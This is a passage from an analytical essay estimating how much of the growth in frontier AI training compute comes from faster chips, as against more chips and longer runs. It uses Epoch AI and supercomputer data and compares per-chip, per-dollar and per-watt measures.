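Adding up the growth rates would be wrong, because the factors multiply. Their logarithms do add up, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The hardware share is therefore

ln 1.41 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 ÷ 1.294 = 27%

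The percentile ranges come from repeating the fit on 500 random resamples of the models. These ranges leave the hardware share fairly uncertain even if the chip trend is exactly right. The share would be 32% if the number of chips and the run length both grew at the low end of their ranges, and about 22% if both grew at the high end.

Missing data adds further uncertainty. The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, but training compute grew 4.17× a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to developers disclosing different facts about different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct estimate. Dividing the chip term by the logarithm of 4.17 instead of 3.65 gives a hardware share of 24%.

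The total growth rate is sensitive to a couple of old models. In a separate study, Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018 excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, and 3.3× a year including them. At 3.3×, the hardware share would be 29%, even with the same improvement in chips.

Utilization could be a fourth factor, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. These suggest that utilization grew about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of compute growth, with a range of 0 to 12%. Including it would lower the hardware share to 25%.

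The result also depends a little on which models count as frontier models. If they are the five largest at any time rather than the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. The very largest runs seem to rely more on big clusters than other large runs do.

The gains counted here as "faster chips" include some from narrower number formats. When Epoch AI knew which format a developer had trained in, it used the chip's peak speed for that format. Otherwise, it assumed the most likely format, usually 16-bit on recent chips. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same H100s would therefore appear to have hardware twice as fast.

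There is no newer set of shares. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on November 5, 2026, lists the same three sources of growth but doesn't give the share from each. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* provides a partial check. It puts growth in the computing power behind frontier runs, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, at about 2.4× a year. The rates in the table multiply to the same figure.

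The hardware share could soon rise even without faster progress in chips, because training runs may stop getting longer. Longer runs have accounted for a third of the growth in training compute, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach their practical limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow only 2.4× a year, and the hardware share would rise from 27% to 40%.

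### What a lag does to growth

Suppose the best chip on the market improves at a constant rate g. For growth of 1.41× a year, g is ln 1.41, or 0.344. A run at time t uses chips that came out L years earlier, so apart from a constant,

logarithm of chip performance in the run = g × (t − L)

Taking the derivative with respect to time gives the growth rate:

growth of chip performance in frontier runs = g × (1 − dL/dt)

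Here dL/dt is the number of years by which the lag lengthens per calendar year. If the lag is constant, dL/dt is zero, and chips in frontier runs improve at the same rate as chips on the market.

If the lag L falls from three years to two over four years, dL/dt is −0.25, so the growth rate is 1.25g, or 1.41^1.25 ≈ 1.54× a year.

| Change in the lag over four years | Chip performance in frontier runs, growth per year | Hardware share |
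|---|---|---|
| Rises by one year | 1.29× | 21% |
| Stays constant | 1.41× | 27% |
| Falls by one year | 1.54× | 31% |
| Falls by two years | 1.67× | 35% |

The shares assume that the number of chips and the length of runs keep growing at Epoch AI's rates.

These changes last only while the lag is changing. Once it settles at two years, hardware growth returns to 1.41× a year and its share of compute growth to 27%. Developers keep a one-time gain of 1.41×, one year's worth of hardware progress, whether the lag took four years to fall or ten. A falling lag can add only so much growth, because a customer can't train on a chip before receiving it.

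The lag lowers the level of training compute. Chip performance grows 1.41× a year, or about 2× in two years, so removing a two-year lag would give a one-time doubling in the performance of the chips used in frontier runs. Training compute grows 4.17× a year and so doubles every 5.8 months. Without the lag, the industry would reach each level of training compute about six months earlier. At these rates, each month of lag delays training compute growth by about a week.

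The same doubling would equal more months of growth if training compute grew more slowly. If it grew only 2.4× a year because runs had stopped getting longer, the doubling would equal almost ten months of growth.

The formula can also be applied to actual chips, using NVIDIA's announcements as launch dates and the first known frontier models as adoption dates. NVIDIA announced the V100 and Blackwell 82 months apart, and the GB200's peak 16-bit performance is 20 times the V100's, which is growth of 1.55× a year. The first frontier models clearly pretrained on each, Megatron-LM and GPT-6 Astra, came out 84 months apart, which gives 1.53×. Counting GPT-5.2 as the first Blackwell model would shorten the interval to 75 months and raise the rate to 1.62×. With Epoch AI's rates for the other two factors, the hardware share would be 32% using announcement dates and between 31% and 34% using adoption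 dates.

Changes in the lag had a larger effect between individual generations. NVIDIA announced the V100 and A100 three years apart, so chip performance at launch grew 1.36× a year. But the lag fell from 28 months to 17, so the first frontier models trained on the two chips appeared only 25 months apart. Chip performance in frontier runs therefore grew 1.55× a year, which would raise the hardware share from 24% to 32%. Between the A100 and H100, the lag lengthened by three months, and performance grew 1.74× a year in frontier runs, compared with 1.88× at launch. The V100-to-A100 effect could mostly disappear if there was an earlier, undisclosed frontier run on the V100.

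This analysis uses peak performance, which exaggerates the gain from switching sooner because the software for a new chip is still immature. Utilization on the H100 rose from 34% in early 2024 to 54% late that year. A developer that moved from chips at 54% utilization to new ones at 34% would at first get about 1.6 times the useful speed from hardware with 2.5 times the peak performance. Epoch AI's method would still record a 2.5-fold hardware gain and count the shortfall as a fall in utilization.

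### How short periods mislead

Frontier developers get faster chips in steps, so the hardware share over a year or two depends mostly on whether the period includes a step. At 4.17× a year, training compute grows 17-fold in two years. Comparing two runs that far apart could give any of these results:

| Chip in the first run | Chip in the second run | Gain in 16-bit peak | Hardware share over two years |
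|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | H100 | none | 0% |
| H100 | GB200 | 2.5× | 32% |
| A100 | H100 | 3.2× | 40% |

The long-run share is 24% on the same total, and none of the three comparisons comes close to it. Looking only at H100 runs might suggest that chips had stopped contributing to compute growth, while starting with the last A100 run might suggest that hardware progress was speeding up.

A single step makes up less of the total growth over a longer period, so including or missing it changes the hardware share less. For a 2.5-fold step, the change is 32 percentage points over two years, 16 over four and 8 over eight.

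By an outside estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and it pretrained Astra on about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Astra had 4 times as many chips, each with 8 times the peak performance, for 32 times the computing power. If both runs lasted about three months at similar utilization, the hardware share of compute growth was ln 8 ÷ ln 32, or 60%. If Astra's run took six months, the share was 50%. Both figures are far above Epoch AI's 27%, mainly because two chip generations separate models released only 42 months apart, and partly because the run length grew little or not at all.

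Even over Epoch AI's much longer period, the hardware share depends on the start year. When Epoch AI started its analysis in 2017 instead of 2018, its estimate of growth in chip performance rose from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. The extra year probably added more chips without tensor cores, which made the later chips look like a bigger improvement. If the other two rates stayed the same, the hardware share would rise from 27% to 33%.

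Because chips improve in steps, Epoch AI also checked whether a straight line described their growth fairly. It fitted a step function to the same data and compared the growth from the first level to the last with the slope of the line. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.79), which supports the average for this period. A different first or last year could add or remove a step.

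Sales figures have the same problem, although they cover far more chips. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Hopper made up most spending, and then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell.

Changes over a single quarter can be even more extreme. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, which helps produce them, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip shipped therefore became 21% faster in three months as production moved to newer models. That pace is unlikely to last, since it would more than double the average chip's speed every year.

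A lull between chip generations can also be mistaken for a lasting slowdown in compute growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in new computing capacity was slowing, but the evidence was not statistically significant, and such a lull could explain it. NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

### Why leading supercomputers show a larger share

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a hardware share for clusters almost twice as large as the one Epoch AI found for training runs. The study collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they came online. Their total performance grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so faster chips supplied half of the growth.

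Pilz and colleagues compare this with AI chips in general, whose 16-bit performance improved by only 1.38× a year. The chips in leading systems improved faster than chips on the market, but this does not necessarily mean that these systems were adopting new chips sooner and sooner.

Under the lag formula, growth of 1.6× instead of 1.38× requires 1 − dL/dt to equal ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.38, which is 1.46. The lag would have had to shrink by 0.46 years every year, or 2.8 years over the whole period.

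The lag could not have shrunk that much. In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, which NVIDIA had announced only 20 months earlier. In March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Most were H100s, which NVIDIA had announced 36 months earlier, and the rest were H200s. By this measure, most of the leading system's chips were older in 2025 than in 2019.

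Pilz and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that leading systems mostly use leading chips while the general trend covers average ones. In support of this, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's data center GPUs as a group grew 62% a year, almost exactly the rate in leading supercomputers. They attribute the slower growth in Epoch AI's general trend to its coverage of some 170 devices, many seldom used for AI, and to its separate treatment of tensor cores and ordinary circuits when measuring speed.

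The second reason matters a lot because tensor cores made 16-bit arithmetic several times faster. Epoch AI reports that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, and it lists tensor-core speeds separately. In the introduction to its hardware database, it reports that raw GPU speed grew only about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and narrower formats. Frontier developers train on tensor cores, so neither figure describes the performance they get from their chips.

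Still, leading chips can't be the whole explanation. An H100 has 7.9 times the 16-bit peak of a V100, and Summit and Colossus held the lead 6.2 years apart, so the chips in the top system improved by only 1.40× a year. The trend across the top ten is steeper, probably because some of the earlier systems had much weaker chips. China's Sunway OceanLight, for example, had more than 100,000 processors, each with about half the 16-bit performance of a V100, judging by the totals in the dataset. Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether to count them as AI chips.

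Looking only at company-owned systems removes most of these oddities. It also removes the gap between the two studies, as long as the comparison leaves out run length, which applies to training runs but not to clusters.

| What the trend covers | Number of chips, growth per year | Performance per chip, growth per year | Hardware share, without run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier runs (Epoch AI) | 1.69× | 1.41× | 40% |
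| Company systems, 16-bit | 1.82× | 1.50× | 40% |
| Company systems, fastest format available | 1.83× | 1.65× | 45% |
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.60× | 50% |

The difference between 27% and 50% has two main causes. Leaving out run length raises the hardware share from 27% to 40%, and adding government and university systems raises it to 50%. Some of those public systems were already very large in 2019, which left less room for growth in the number of chips.

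The third row shows the effect of number formats. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance for their main results because developers rarely disclose which format they train in, and a chip that supports 8-bit arithmetic may have been used for 16-bit training in its first years.

The exact match at 40% is partly luck. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset contains only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, although Google trained many frontier models on TPUs. For about half of the 25 largest training runs, the dataset contains no system that could plausibly have been used. They also usually had to date a system by its first public report, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. A constant delay would not affect the growth rates.

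### Performance per chip and performance per dollar

All of these shares are based on chip counts, and newer chips usually cost more, so part of the apparent improvement in hardware is higher spending per chip. A developer that replaces two chips with one that is twice as fast and twice as expensive gets the same computing power for the same money. But in a decomposition by chip, performance per chip has doubled and the number of chips has halved.

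Splitting the same computing power by money avoids this:

number of chips × performance per chip = spending on chips × performance per dollar

The H100 is the clearest case of a new chip's higher price offsetting much of its gain in speed. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023, and its figures imply about $12,000 for an A100. With $300 million, a developer could have bought 25,000 A100s, with a combined peak of 7.8 EFLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 9.9 EFLOP/s. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast, but the developer gets only about 1.3 times the computing power for the same money.

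| Step | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Two-year hardware share by chip | Two-year hardware share by dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, late 2023 prices | 3.2× | 1.26× | 40% | 8% |
| H100 to GB200, late 2025 prices | 2.5× | 1.76× | 32% | 20% |

The step to the H100 looks larger than the step to the GB200 when measured per chip, but smaller when measured per dollar. The per-dollar comparison counts only the price of the chip. A developer also pays for servers, networks and buildings, and needs less of each with fewer chips, so the H100's real advantage was probably greater than 1.26 times. Epoch AI also uses one representative price for most chips, while actual prices vary by customer and order size.

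Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of NVIDIA's data center GPUs rose 15% a year from 2007 to 2025. As a result, 16-bit performance grew 62% a year per chip but 41% a year per dollar. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose 23% a year. The price analysis leaves out about a third of the GPUs because NVIDIA usually doesn't publish prices for its most advanced chips.

The data on company-owned systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* allow the same comparison for large clusters, with electric power as a third measure. The last column also includes growth in run length, at Epoch AI's rate of 1.53× a year.

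| Unit | Number of units, growth per year | Performance per unit, growth per year | Hardware share of a system's growth | Hardware share with run length included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.82× | 1.50× | 40% | 28% |
| Dollar | 2.06× | 1.33× | 28% | 20% |
| Watt | 2.16× | 1.27× | 24% | 17% |

Better hardware's share of the growth in training compute is nearly the same as Epoch AI's 27% when measured per chip, and about a fifth when measured per dollar. In the per-dollar measure, most of the rest came from spending more and training for longer. Pilz and colleagues estimated most of the costs from list prices and a standard discount, and think a typical figure could be off by a factor of three. But an error that stayed the same from year to year would not change the growth rate.

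More recent power figures support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Performance per watt therefore accounts for 30% of the growth in computing capacity. For OpenAI, Epoch AI estimates that power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while compute grew about fourfold a year, which puts the share from performance per watt at 21%. The 24% for the company systems lies between the two.

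The newest spending figures cover the cost of training runs. Epoch AI says that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and training costs are rising 3.5× a year. At those rates, compute per dollar would be growing 1.43× a year and supplying 22% of the growth in training compute, close to the 20% in the table.

That agreement is fragile, because small differences in cost growth change the hardware share a lot. An earlier estimate from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, based on models published up to the end of 2023, put cost growth at 2.4× a year. Combined with compute growth of 4.17×, it would give a hardware share of 39%. In each calculation, the cost and compute growth rates come from different sets of models, so neither result deserves much confidence by itself.

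The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar across all chips sold since 2023 is well above the 33% in company systems. The 49% figure covers a shorter, later period that ends with the switch to Blackwell, and it includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, mostly because the H100's price includes NVIDIA's profit. A shift in sales from NVIDIA's chips to Google's would raise the average even if neither company improved its hardware.

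The most useful share depends on what limits the developer. If TSMC can package only a limited number of chips, performance per chip determines how much computing power the industry can add. Performance per watt matters most to a developer short of electricity, and performance per dollar to one short of money.

A shorter lag also adds less computing power when hardware progress is measured per dollar. At 1.33× a year, two years of progress give a developer with a fixed budget 1.8 times as much computing power, equal to about five months of compute growth instead of six. Early buyers also tend to pay more. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a developer that bought two years late paid 13% less for the same chip.
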